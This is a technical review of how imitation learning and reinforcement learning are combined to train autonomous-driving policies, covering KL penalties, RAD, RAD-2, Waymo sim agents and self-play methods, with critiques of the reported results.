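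Many systems use more than one of these methods. RAD, a camera-based policy from 2025, starts with imitation and then alternates between reinforcement learning and imitation. AXE, the driving-challenge entry whose planner can run red lights, starts with imitation and then adds a KL penalty. So the main choice is usually how much weight to give the human data once the policy can drive.

### What a KL penalty does to each action

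Take a single state, and suppose the critic's values Q(a) are fixed. Training chooses the policy π to

maximize Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π_ref(a)],

where π_ref is the anchor and both sums run over all actions. The second sum is the KL divergence, and β sets its weight. Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the solution needs a multiplier μ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

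Q(a) − β log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] − β − μ = 0.

The terms β and μ are the same for every action, so they only affect the overall scale. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β).

The best policy therefore multiplies the anchor's probability for each action by a factor proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value. For a whole drive, the same formula holds if Q also subtracts the KL penalties the policy will incur later. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

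Suppose the car is approaching the double-parked van and can either brake or hold its speed. The anchor brakes with probability 0.05, and the critic rates braking 3 points higher than holding speed. The anchor's odds of braking are 0.05/0.95, about 0.053. With β = 1, the formula multiplies these odds by e³, about 20, which gives odds of 1.06 and a braking probability of 51%. With β = 0.5, it multiplies them by e⁶, about 403, and the probability rises to 95.5%.

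The result is very different if the recordings contain almost no braking in such a state. The next table repeats the calculation with the same 3-point advantage, but for an anchor that brakes once in 10,000 times.

| Anchor's braking probability | Policy's braking probability, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 95.5% | 99.99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 94% |

With a small enough β, the critic can outweigh the anchor, but the critic's errors also have a larger effect. If the critic overrates an action by half a point, the odds of that action rise by a factor of 1.6 with β = 1 and 7.4 with β = 0.25. Lowering β has this effect in every state, including ordinary ones where the anchor was right.

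If the anchor gives a maneuver a probability of exactly zero, the policy can't choose it at any value of β. AXE has a similar limit because its planner picks from 8,192 trajectories, which Lim and colleagues obtained by clustering recorded driving and its mirror images. They acknowledge that the planner can't produce tight U-turns or multi-point turns.

### Maneuvers that the policy never tries

Initializing a policy with imitation learning can suppress rare maneuvers even without a KL penalty. Most RL algorithms learn from actions the policy takes, so a policy that brakes once in 10,000 decisions has few chances to learn that braking prevents collisions.

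The choice of training scenes can make this worse. When every attempt at a scene ends the same way, RL has little to learn from, so designers often drop such scenes. Lim and colleagues ran the last part of their RL training only on 894 scenes in which the policy had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This saves time on scenes the policy always passes, but it also removes those in which it always crashes. In some of the removed scenes, the right maneuver may be too rare for the policy to have tried.

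Before starting RL, designers can take hard scenes with a known good response and measure the probability that the imitation policy gives to that response. If the probability is close to zero, a larger collision penalty may not help much, and artificial examples or forced exploration would probably be more useful.

### How a KL penalty differs from a cloning term

BC-SAC's cloning term and a KL penalty both keep the policy near human driving, but they penalize different changes. Suppose the recorded driver always held speed in some state, and the critic's value for braking there is 3 points higher than for holding speed. Under the BC-SAC objective with λ = 1, the best policy would brake about 61% of the time, provided the state is equally common in both of the objective's averages. Under the KL penalty with β = 1 and an anchor policy that brakes once in 10,000 times, it would brake 0.2% of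 the time.

The opposite happens when the critic rates a common human action 10 points worse than the alternative. In the earlier BC-SAC example, the best policy still chose that action about 12% of the time. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the policy would choose it less than 0.1% of the time, even if the anchor chose it 95% of the time.

A cloning term therefore makes it hard for the policy to drop behaviors that people showed in the recordings, while a KL penalty makes it hard to add behaviors that the anchor didn't have. The KL penalty is the better choice when the recordings contain bad habits. The cloning term interferes less with learning emergency maneuvers that the recordings lack.

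The cloning term applies only to recorded states, while the KL penalty applies to every state the policy reaches. The anchor was trained on almost no near-collisions, so in those states the penalty pulls the policy toward actions that are little more than guesses.

### Anchors that move

The anchor can change during training. *CRAFT*, by Yang and colleagues, penalizes departures from a slowly updated average of the policy itself. A moving anchor limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can go. Suppose the new policy replaces the anchor after each round of training in the example where the anchor brakes once in 10,000 times. With β = 1, the braking probability would be 0.2% after one round, 3.9% after two, 45% after three and 94% after four. The policy can eventually learn to brake, but it can also drift away from human driving in the same way.

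Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm in both RAD and AXE, has a similar built-in limit. In each update, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage from its value under the previous policy. This keeps training stable but doesn't tie the policy to human data.

β alone is also a poor guide to how closely a policy follows its anchor. Lim and colleagues used β = 0.02. By the formula, an advantage of only 0.18 would then raise an action's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5. But they rescaled the advantages in each batch, so the 0.18 isn't in points of reward. They also froze all 48.3 million parameters of the imitation policy, trained only 0.54 million added ones, stopped an update early if the measured KL divergence passed 0.045, and ran 460 updates in the whole RL stage. These limits may have done more than β to keep the policy near the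 anchor. AXE illustrates the method, but Lim and colleagues don't report a score for the imitation policy without RL, so their results aren't evidence that the method works.

### RAD's test of the mixing ratio

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of changing the share of imitation. Its policy drives from camera images, so training requires a simulator that can produce realistic images from wherever the car goes. The simulator uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as many small translucent blobs and can render it from positions where the original camera never was. The other road users move by log replay, meaning they repeat their recorded movements.

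Gao and colleagues started with 2,000 hours of human driving, picked 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision, and reconstructed each one. They used 3,968 of the scenes for RL and kept 337 for testing.

Training had three stages. The network first learned to recognize lanes, traffic signals and other road users. The policy then learned to imitate human driving. In the third stage, PPO steps alternated with imitation steps. To set the vehicle's motion over the next half second, the policy chooses one of 61 sideways movements, up to 75 cm each way, and one of 61 forward movements, up to 15 m.

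The reward has four terms, all of them penalties:

- The car hits a moving road user.
- The car hits a fixed obstacle.
- The car is more than 2 m from the nearest point on the human driver's path.
- The car's heading differs by more than 40 degrees from the human's at the matching point.

Each of these events ends the drive because the rendered images usually become unreliable afterwards. Two of the four terms come from the human recording, so even the "RL only" policy in the next table uses human data. That policy also starts from the imitation policy of the second stage.

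The collision ratio is the share of the 337 test scenes in which the car hit something. The second column converts it to a number of scenes. Jerk measures how abruptly acceleration changes, so lower values mean a smoother ride.

| RL steps : imitation steps | Scenes with a collision | Collision ratio | Ratio of scenes in which the car strayed from the human path | Average distance from the human path (m) | Longitudinal jerk | Lateral jerk |
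|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77 | 0.229 | 0.066 | 0.238 | 3.928 | 0.103 |
| 2:1 | 46 | 0.137 | 0.059 | 0.274 | 4.538 | 0.092 |
| 4:1 | 30 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.257 | 4.495 | 0.082 |
| 8:1 | 42 | 0.125 | 0.084 | 0.323 | 5.285 | 0.115 |
| RL only | 48 | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.345 | 4.204 | 0.085 |

The 4:1 mix had 61% fewer collisions than imitation only, a difference of about five standard errors if scenes are independent. Its lead is about two standard errors over RL only and about one and a half over 8:1. Gao and colleagues give one result per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and they compared the ratios on the same 337 scenes they used for their final results. The evidence is therefore strong that adding RL helped, moderate that keeping some imitation helped, and weak that 4:1 is the best ratio tested.

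Other teams can't simply copy the ratio either, because its effect depends on batch sizes. Gao and colleagues used batches of 32 for RL and 128 for imitation. If both numbers count the same kind of example, a 4:1 ratio of RL to imitation steps means equal amounts of RL and human data.

The safer 4:1 policy had 14% higher longitudinal jerk than the imitation-only policy, so passengers would feel harsher braking and acceleration, but its lateral jerk was 20% lower. The 8:1 policy had the highest longitudinal jerk, while the RL-only policy was smoother than any of the mixes. Either more RL doesn't always make the ride harsher, or the differences are partly noise.

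Gao and colleagues also compared RAD with three published imitation planners trained on the same amount of human driving. They base their claim of a threefold reduction in collision ratio on the best of these, VADv2, which had a ratio of 0.270. The reduction is 2.6-fold against their own imitation-only policy, which is a better baseline because it shares RAD's network.

### What RAD needed besides PPO

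Alternating PPO with imitation did not by itself reduce collisions in RAD. Without the auxiliary objectives, this training gave a collision ratio of 0.249, compared with 0.229 for imitation only.

The auxiliary objectives set the direction in which the policy changes. If the car was about to hit something ahead, training moves probability from all faster actions to all slower ones. If a fixed obstacle is on the left, it moves probability from steering left to steering right. Similar rules bring the car back when it strays from the human path. PPO alone changes only the probabilities of actions the policy tried, whereas these rules can favor hard braking even if the policy never braked hard. That may be why they helped so much, though Gao and colleagues attribute the effect more generally to denser feedback.

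Training with the auxiliary objectives but without PPO gave a ratio of 0.187, so neither part worked well without the other. RAD's result depends on both the collision penalty and a good deal of hand-written knowledge about how to avoid a crash.

Some of that knowledge limits what the policy can learn from a collision. Penalties for hitting moving road users change only the policy's speed, and penalties for hitting fixed obstacles change only its steering. This simplifies learning, but if a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, RAD's collision penalty trains the policy only to slow down, not to swerve, even if the next lane is empty. Gao and colleagues also say that their reconstructions still render pedestrians poorly, because people change shape as they move.

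With all four penalty terms, the collision ratio was 0.089. Removing the penalty for hitting moving road users raised it to 0.238, as one would expect. More surprisingly, removing a penalty for leaving the human path also raised it, to 0.151 without the position term and 0.166 without the heading term.

Log replay may be one reason that close imitation works well in tests. The human driver got through each scene safely, so following the recorded path at the recorded times avoids collisions in the replay. Staying close to that path and timing is therefore a good way to avoid replayed traffic, but it may not be the best way to avoid traffic that reacts. Tests in log replay probably overstate how closely a policy should follow the human driver, and the best mix of imitation and reinforcement learning could include less imitation in a reactive simulator.

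### Putting human data in the reward

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, kept human data in training without a cloning term or an anchor. The researchers, most of them at Waymo, studied simulated road users, which Waymo needs to test its driving software. A single network controls every road user in the scene, choosing one of 169 accelerations for each at every step, much as a language model picks the next word.

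Peng and colleagues first trained this network to imitate recorded traffic. They then let it run a scene for eight seconds and gave each road user the reward

r = −(distance from its recorded position at that moment, in meters) − λ × (1 if it overlaps another road user, otherwise 0).

With λ = 2, a step spent in a collision costs as much as being two meters farther from the recording.

The updates used REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest RL algorithms. For each action, it adds up the discounted rewards that follow and compares the sum with the batch average. Actions with above-average sums become more likely, and the others less likely. REINFORCE needs no critic, and it works with a yes-or-no collision signal, which methods that pass gradients through the simulator can't use.

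The main test was the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how realistic simulated traffic is. It runs each scene 32 times and measures how likely the recorded outcome is, given those runs. Higher scores are better, and the recordings themselves score 1.000 for collisions. Because the collision score is based on this likelihood, a score of 0.863 doesn't mean that 86.3% of scenes were free of collisions.

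The table gives results for the smaller of two networks, with one million parameters.

| Training | Collision score | Average distance from the recording (m) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.544 | 6.332 | 0.490 |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | 0.834 | 2.405 | 0.590 |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 2 | 0.863 | 2.436 | 0.597 |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 5 | 0.844 | 2.838 | 0.595 |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 10 | 0.831 | 3.058 | 0.594 |

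Fine-tuning with λ = 2 raised the collision score by 0.319. With λ = 0, which removes the collision penalty from the reward, the score still rose by 0.290. About 90% of the improvement thus came from practicing in closed loop to stay near the recording, and about 10% from the penalty. With λ = 10, the collision score was slightly lower than with no penalty. Peng and colleagues suggest that distance from the recording gives the network feedback at every step, while collisions are rare and noisy, so a large λ masks the more useful signal.

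This supports the suspicion that much of hybrids' gain over cloning comes from closed-loop training. It doesn't contradict BC-SAC's results, because Peng and colleagues measured realism, not safety, and too few collisions could also make traffic unrealistic.

Starting from an imitation-trained network also mattered. A network trained on the same reward without imitation had a collision score of 0.239 and an overall score of 0.320, well below imitation alone. Fine-tuning did slightly lower the scores for realistic acceleration and turning.

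### A test of whether better traffic ranks planners better

Peng and colleagues then asked whether the fine-tuned traffic would help engineers choose between versions of driving software. They built 64 simple planners, each of which simulates a fixed set of maneuvers and takes the first step of the best one. The planners differed in how many maneuvers they simulated, from 9 to 81, and how far ahead they simulated them. They ran each planner in traffic controlled by the network and compared the resulting ranking of planners with the ranking in log replay.

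Fine-tuning raised the rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) from 0.859 to 0.865 for the smaller network and from 0.845 to 0.866 for a network with 10 million parameters. The gains are small, and Peng and colleagues give no margin of error.

Log replay is also a questionable standard of comparison. Peng and colleagues chose it as the most neutral reference available, but they acknowledge that it is biased against cautious planners. The fine-tuning reward pulls every road user toward its recorded path, so agreement with log replay would probably increase somewhat even if the traffic had become less responsive. The test shows that rankings from the fine-tuned traffic are slightly closer to those from log replay, but not whether they are closer to those on real roads.

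### Letting imitation propose and RL choose

Designers can also use imitation and RL for separate steps. In Nuro's CIMRL (2024), a model trained by imitation proposes several trajectories, and a policy trained by RL with safety constraints picks one. Every option then resembles human driving, and RL only has to learn to choose among them.

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea further. A generator trained on about 50,000 hours of human driving proposes 32 trajectories at a time, and a second network scores them. RL trains the second network on the outcomes of simulated drives. One reward depends on the shortest time to collision during the drive, and the other is highest when the car covers between 5% and 10% more distance than the human did.

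Even a good scorer can't help if all the proposals are bad, so Gao and colleagues also changed the generator. When a simulated drive came too close to a collision, they kept the planned path but slowed the car down. When the car lagged behind the human driver and had room, they sped it up. They then trained the generator to reproduce the corrected plans. They list this step under RL, but it is closer to imitating a corrected version of the policy's own driving, and it never changes the steering.

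The next table gives results for different combinations. The collision rates come from 512 test clips chosen for their risk, and the last column comes from 512 other clips chosen to test progress.

| Training after the initial imitation | Collision rate | At-fault collision rate | Share of clips in which the car covered the full distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.533 | 0.264 | 0.516 |
| Speed corrections | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.391 |
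| Speed corrections and more imitation | 0.403 | 0.197 | 0.527 |
| RL scorer | 0.337 | 0.166 | 0.728 |
| Speed corrections, more imitation and RL scorer | 0.234 | 0.092 | 0.736 |

The second and third rows directly show the effect of more human data. When Gao and colleagues added imitation back to the generator's training, the car completed the distance more often, but the collision rate rose from 0.287 to 0.403, undoing almost half of the safety gain from the speed corrections. They write that the added imitation restored progress while maintaining the safety gains, which doesn't fit their figures.

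The complete system did best on both measures, so a good scorer can make up for a generator that follows humans more closely. But the comparison lacks a version that has the speed corrections and the scorer without the added imitation, so it can't show whether the extra imitation raised or lowered the final collision rate.

Increasing the number of proposed trajectories from 32 to 128 didn't make the system safer either. The collision rate stayed at 0.234, while the share of clips with full distance rose from 0.736 to 0.814. If the generator rarely proposes the safe maneuver, a longer list may only add more versions of the same plans. Alternatively, the scorer may fail to recognize safe plans.

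In a test on 256 reconstructed 3D scenes, RAD-2 had a collision rate of 0.250 (64 collisions) and the original RAD had 0.281 (72 collisions), a difference that could easily be chance. RAD-2's at-fault collision rate was also lower, at 0.078 against 0.113.

### Whether imitation should come first

Researchers disagree about the order in which to use the imitation and reinforcement signals. Yang and colleagues' survey of post-training treats starting with imitation as standard. Its general objective restricts the search for improvements to a neighborhood of the imitation policy, often with an added penalty for distance from a reference policy. Peng and colleagues also argue for this order, because a policy that trains on both signals from scratch has to explore and learn basic driving at the same time.

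Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* that a policy fine-tuned by RL can drift until it drives worse than before, and that its dependence on the imitation policy limits how good it can become. They also object to alternating imitation and RL updates. Alternation limits drift, but both kinds of update change the same network, and if they conflict, training may settle on a poor compromise.

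Their alternative trains two branches in parallel. One imitates human trajectories, and the other learns to improve them by generating versions that go further left or right, speed up or slow down. A simulator scores the versions, and RL favors those that score above their group's average. When the system drives, the first branch's plan replaces the human trajectory. The second branch generates alternatives to that plan, and a learned reward model picks one.

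Because the second branch tries every direction by design, it doesn't depend on the imitation policy braking or swerving by chance. RAD's auxiliary objectives address the same problem. Keeping the branches separate also avoids conflicting updates, but it creates a mismatch between training and use. The second branch trains on human trajectories but has to work with the imitation branch's plans, which will be worse in hard scenes.

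Lian and colleagues tested the system on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories in recorded scenes. They report that it consistently beats existing RL fine-tuning methods, with a best score of 91.2 on the first version of the benchmark. The recorded human drivers scored 94.7 on the same scenes.

Lian and colleagues also applied the second branch to the human drivers' own trajectories. This raised the average score on the first version of the test from 94.7 to 95.5. On the second version, in scenes where the human had scored below 80, the average rose from 50.0 to 60.8. In those scenes, compliance with traffic lights improved from 70.4 to 77.5, while one of the two comfort scores fell from 56.6 to 49.3. These results support the argument that a policy shouldn't be limited to matching human driving. Their examples of why include a recorded driver in Singapore on the wrong side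 of the road and one in Las Vegas who turned left against the light. But the second branch trained on a reward with much the same components as the test score, so some improvement was to be expected, and a better score for a short plan doesn't show that the car would drive better in closed loop.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. Yang and colleagues classify the parallel system as post-training, even though its RL branch doesn't need a pretrained imitation policy. That branch does refine an imitation policy's plan when the system drives. *DAP* combines the categories by using BC-SAC's joint objective in a second stage after ordinary imitation. For RAD-2, Gao and colleagues found that training the generator and the scorer together worked better than training one after the other, but both versions began with imitation.

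None of these studies compares all the sequences on the same network, data and closed-loop test. On the present evidence, imitation is a good place to start, because leaving it out made the result far worse in Peng and colleagues' test. It is less clear whether to keep using human data afterwards. RAD's results support doing so, but RAD-2's show that it can bring collisions back. A reasonable default is to start with imitation, keep a moderate amount of it during RL, and test several weights, counting collisions and progress separately.

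### Penalizing different actions or different states

A KL penalty compares actions one state at a time, which can be a poor measure of how differently two policies drive. If the anchor would pull into the oncoming lane to pass the van with probability 0.01, and the new policy does so with probability 0.5, the KL divergence for that decision is about 1.6. If the car then stays in the oncoming lane for ten seconds, and the anchor would also have stayed there once it was in that lane, the penalty doesn't grow. Another policy might stay in its lane and brake in slightly different small steps, with a divergence of 0.05 at each of 100 steps. Its total penalty would be 5, about three times as large, even though passengers couldn't tell its driving from the anchor's.

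*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that the penalty should instead compare how often the two policies visit each state and what they do there. The paper is about reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the written reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted.

They show that a penalty of this kind can guarantee a real improvement. Suppose that, over the anchor's driving, the written reward has a correlation of r with true driving quality. If the new policy raises the written reward by g standard deviations, then true quality rises by at least

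[g − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r

standard deviations. Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there. The guarantee is useful only when this number is positive.

If the anchor spends 0.1% of its time in the oncoming lane and the new policy spends 5%, that difference alone makes χ² about 2.4. If the match between the written reward and true quality is r = 0.8, the policy would have to raise the written reward by more than 0.93 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any real improvement. The policy can safely move further from the anchor as r increases, and at r = 1, a perfect match, the distance doesn't matter.

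In simulated tasks such as traffic control and insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing differences in visited states prevented reward hacking better than penalizing differences in actions. The state penalty is harder to apply because nobody can count visits to every possible traffic scene, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator to estimate the difference, as adversarial imitation methods such as MGAIL do.

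Peng and colleagues' traffic model and RAD already penalize states more simply, by their distance from a recording. They measure that distance differently, which matters when there is more than one good option. Suppose the recorded driver passed the van and the policy waits behind it. Peng and colleagues' reward compares positions at the same moment, so the penalty grows with every second of delay. RAD's position term uses the nearest point on the recorded path, so waiting longer doesn't increase the penalty. A comparison with all recorded driving would penalize neither waiting nor passing, as long as human drivers often do both.

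Penalizing unusual states still discourages rare maneuvers that the car may need. Recorded drivers almost never drive on the shoulder, so a state penalty counts against an emergency swerve onto an empty one, just as a KL penalty on actions would. In both cases, the collision penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty for departing from human data when the swerve is needed.

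## Starting from simulated self-play and adding a little human data

The hybrids described so far mostly learn to drive from people and then use penalties to correct their mistakes. Some research groups reverse this order, so that policies learn to drive by trial and error in simulation, with a simple reward, and human recordings only make their driving style more like people's. Most of this training uses self-play, in which copies of one policy control every road user. At first the copies drive almost at random and crash constantly. As they improve, so does the traffic around them, and nobody has to script the other road users or replay them from a log.

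Self-play works well as long as the policy drives only among copies of itself. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues gave each road user 1 point for reaching its goal and subtracted 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. After a day of training on one GPU, an average of 0.44% of road users per scene collided in scenes not used in training.

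### Conventions that people don't share

A chess program that beats strong copies of itself will usually also beat people. Driving is different because it requires coordination. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and pass safely only if both keep right or both keep left. If other cars keep right with probability q and a collision gives a reward of −1, keeping right has an average return of −(1 − q) and keeping left has −q. At q = 0.5, neither side is better. If early training happens to make keeping left slightly more common, it becomes the better choice for every copy of the driving policy, and soon they all do it. The copies no longer collide with each other, but they would crash every time they met a person who keeps right.

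In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) give this example and add that copies of a policy may drive closer together than human reaction times allow. They trained a policy by self-play on 200 scenes, rewarding it only for reaching its goal. In unseen scenes, its collision rate was 8.9% among copies of itself and 27.3% among replayed human traffic. Replayed cars can't react, which probably explains some of the increase. But a behavior-cloned policy had a collision rate of about 14% in both kinds of traffic, so replayed traffic isn't harder for every policy.

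### Putting the conventions in the reward

One way to avoid strange conventions is to write a more detailed reward. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulator called GIGAFLOW and no human driving data. Its reward has nine terms, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). The reward covers reaching the goal, collisions, lane position and direction, red lights, stop signs, and harsh acceleration and jerk.

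The weights on these terms vary at random from one simulated driver to the next, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Each driver observes only its own weights, so the policy has to cope with unpredictable neighbors even though all the drivers are copies of the same network.

Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, on variations of eight synthetic maps. It took under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million km, the computing cost less than $8,000.

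The policy beat the previous best results on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of them. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed each collision and judged that the policy was at fault in five and could not have avoided the others. They also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in self-play, but this doesn't show how the policy would do among people.

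In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a group at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to build a similar system for their city. They used a single GPU and models about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30, while GIGAFLOW scored 93. One of the two avoided collisions nearly as well as GIGAFLOW, but it often broke traffic rules, got stuck or left its route.

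Some of these failures follow directly from the reward. The Tartu simulator penalized a car for crossing the line at a red light, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the group inspected, the policy drove around the line through the oncoming lane. The reward also had no term for stop signs, because the group treats them as yield signs, and the policy usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. This is sensible when every car runs the same policy, but other drivers may expect a car to stop.

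*DriveZero* also trains its teacher policy without imitation, but by default only one car in each scene learns, and the other traffic is rule-based or replayed. The team at the carmaker Xiaomi uses self-play in the version it deploys on real cars, although self-play made little difference on nuPlan, where the test traffic is rule-based.

On nuPlan, the teacher scored higher than a replay of the human driver's path. The camera-based policy that learned from it scored 94.8 on the first version of NAVSIM, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 with extra simulated training data. The network that ranks the policy's possible paths was trained on the benchmark's scoring rule, which the human drivers weren't trying to satisfy, so these scores don't show that the policy drives better than a person.

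*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* trains both a teacher and a camera-based policy through self-play. Copies of the camera-based policy drive through simple rendered scenes in which vehicles are boxes, while the teacher labels what each copy should do next, as in DAgger. The researchers then retrain only the part that interprets images, so that it works with real cameras. In the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM, the policy scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same network trained on human trajectories. With a stronger network, the scores were closer, at 38.5 and 35.7 respectively, and the version trained on human trajectories did better at the most extreme difficulty level, scoring 32.5 against 21.6.

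### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues wanted human-compatible driving without a reward function that has many terms. In their method, spiced self-play, a road user gets +1 for coming within two meters of its goal, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They then use a small amount of human data to steer the policy toward human conventions.

They first trained an anchor by behavior cloning, using only the paths of the cars that recorded the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with expert drivers at the wheel. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so 200 scenes provide 30 minutes of driving. They froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play, using PPO to

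minimize L_PPO + λ E[ Σ τ(a | s) log( τ(a | s) / π(a | s) ) ].

L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, τ is the anchor, π is the policy, and λ = 0.075. The average covers the states the policy visits in self-play, so the anchor can influence the policy in situations the human drivers never entered. Training lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer GPU.

This penalty reverses the order of the two policies in the KL penalty derived earlier. Since τ is fixed, minimizing it is the same as maximizing λ Σ τ(a | s) log π(a | s), which is a cloning term with the anchor's probabilities in place of the human's actions. In the earlier example, the anchor brakes once in 10,000 times and braking is worth 3 points more than holding speed. With a weight of 1, the best policy brakes about 67% of the time under this penalty, compared with 0.2% under the earlier one. The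 policy can therefore learn emergency maneuvers that the anchor almost never makes.

The anchor drives poorly. After training on 30 minutes of data, it reached its goal without a collision or off-road event in only 37% of test scenes, compared with about 97% for the final policy.

The next table gives the results on 10,000 unseen scenes in which the other road users replay human recordings. A collision counts as at-fault if the policy's car was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. The last row is an imitation model that was also fine-tuned in closed loop.

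| Training | At-fault collisions (%) | All collisions (%) | Off-road events (%) | Goal reached without either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play and 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| Self-play and 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
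| Imitation, full dataset (52 days) | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

Adding 30 minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the imitation model's rate. An imitation model trained on the same 30 minutes had an at-fault rate of 12.5%, so the Waymo scenes are varied enough that not every method can learn them from half an hour of data. The imitation model's low figure in the last column mostly reflects drives that didn't reach the goal, since collisions and off-road events together occurred in at most 5.5% of its drives.

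The benefit looks smaller when all failures are counted. With 30 minutes of human data, the share of drives that reached the goal without an incident was almost the same as with no human data. Total collisions fell by only about a quarter, and off-road events more than doubled. With 10 minutes of data, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, even though at-fault collisions fell.

### Slower driving and its side effects

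The human data made the policy drive much more slowly. Without an anchor, it took an average of 38 steps (3.8 seconds) to finish a scene and often drove through narrow gaps. With the anchor, it took 64 steps, kept larger gaps and gave way at intersections. Its average error relative to the human driver along the direction of travel fell from 13.3 m to 5.6 m.

The reward partly explains why the original policy drove so fast. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal is worth 0.68 points after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. Assuming any crash happens at the moment of arrival, the faster drive has the higher average return until its collision risk reaches about 11%. Some of the anchor's benefit may therefore come from correcting a badly balanced reward. A larger collision penalty or a discount factor closer to 1 might have achieved part of the improvement without human data, but Cornelisse and colleagues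 didn't test this.

Slower driving may also explain why the anchored policies had more collisions that the rule didn't attribute to them. These occurred in 0.6% of drives with no human data, 2.5% with 10 minutes and 1.3% with 30 minutes. Some may be replayed cars running into the slower car, and others may be mistakes by the policy that the rule doesn't count against it.

The increase in off-road events may come from the human recordings. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the recorded paths in the simulator, 0.8% left the road, and this rose to 1.2% when they rounded the movements to the policy's set of actions. An anchor trained on these paths would tend to pass on the same errors.

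At-fault collisions also became less severe with human data, according to Cornelisse and colleagues. They estimated how much each crash changed the car's velocity, a common predictor of injury. The share of crashes with a change above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, and the average change fell from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s. However, the 2.10 m/s average for the policy without human data is inconsistent with the published shares above 1, 5 and 15 mph, which imply an average of more than 2.5 m/s. A reduction in severity is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

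### A smaller gain in traffic that reacts

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies in the 200 unseen scenes where the recording car's path crossed other road users' paths most often. They ran each scene ten times with replayed traffic and ten times with reactive, rule-based traffic.

| Human data | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic (%) | At-fault collisions, rule-based traffic (%) |
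|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 10 minutes | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 30 minutes | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 hours | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 30 hours | 2.1 | 2.2 |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by 47% in replayed traffic and 26% in traffic that reacted. With 3 hours, the reductions were 43% and 5%. The published standard errors, about 0.4 points, seem to treat the ten runs of a scene as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gain in reactive traffic could be close to zero for the smaller amounts of data. The cars that reacted were rule-based, so this test doesn't show whether the policy has learned conventions that human drivers would recognize.

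The advantage over imitation also disappeared in these scenes. The fine-tuned imitation model had an at-fault rate of 2.7% in replayed traffic, about the same as spiced self-play with 30 minutes or 3 hours of data. Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies kept the same margin over the imitation model, which doesn't fit these figures. Their policies did reach the goal far more often, though.

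Another of their experiments shows that results depend heavily on the test traffic. Policies trained directly against replayed humans had an at-fault rate of 0.2–0.3% in replayed traffic, lower than any spiced policy, but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. A policy can do well in log replay by learning to avoid cars that never react, which is a different skill from driving among cars that do.

### Weaker and stronger anchors

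Spiced self-play builds on human-regularized PPO, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced in 2024. Both methods use the same form of penalty and take their anchor from 30 minutes of driving. In replayed traffic, the anchor in human-regularized PPO cut collisions from 27.3% to 14.7% and raised the share of cars that reached their goal from 67.4% to 76.3%. But off-road events increased from 7.0% to 9.3%, as they also did with spiced self-play.

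Both methods used the same amount of human data, so the amount can't explain why the later policies collided so much less. The later study used about 140 times as many training steps, up to 250 times as many scenes, and an explicit collision penalty. The tests also differed. The policy controlled a random car in each scene in the earlier test, and the car that made the recording in the later one.

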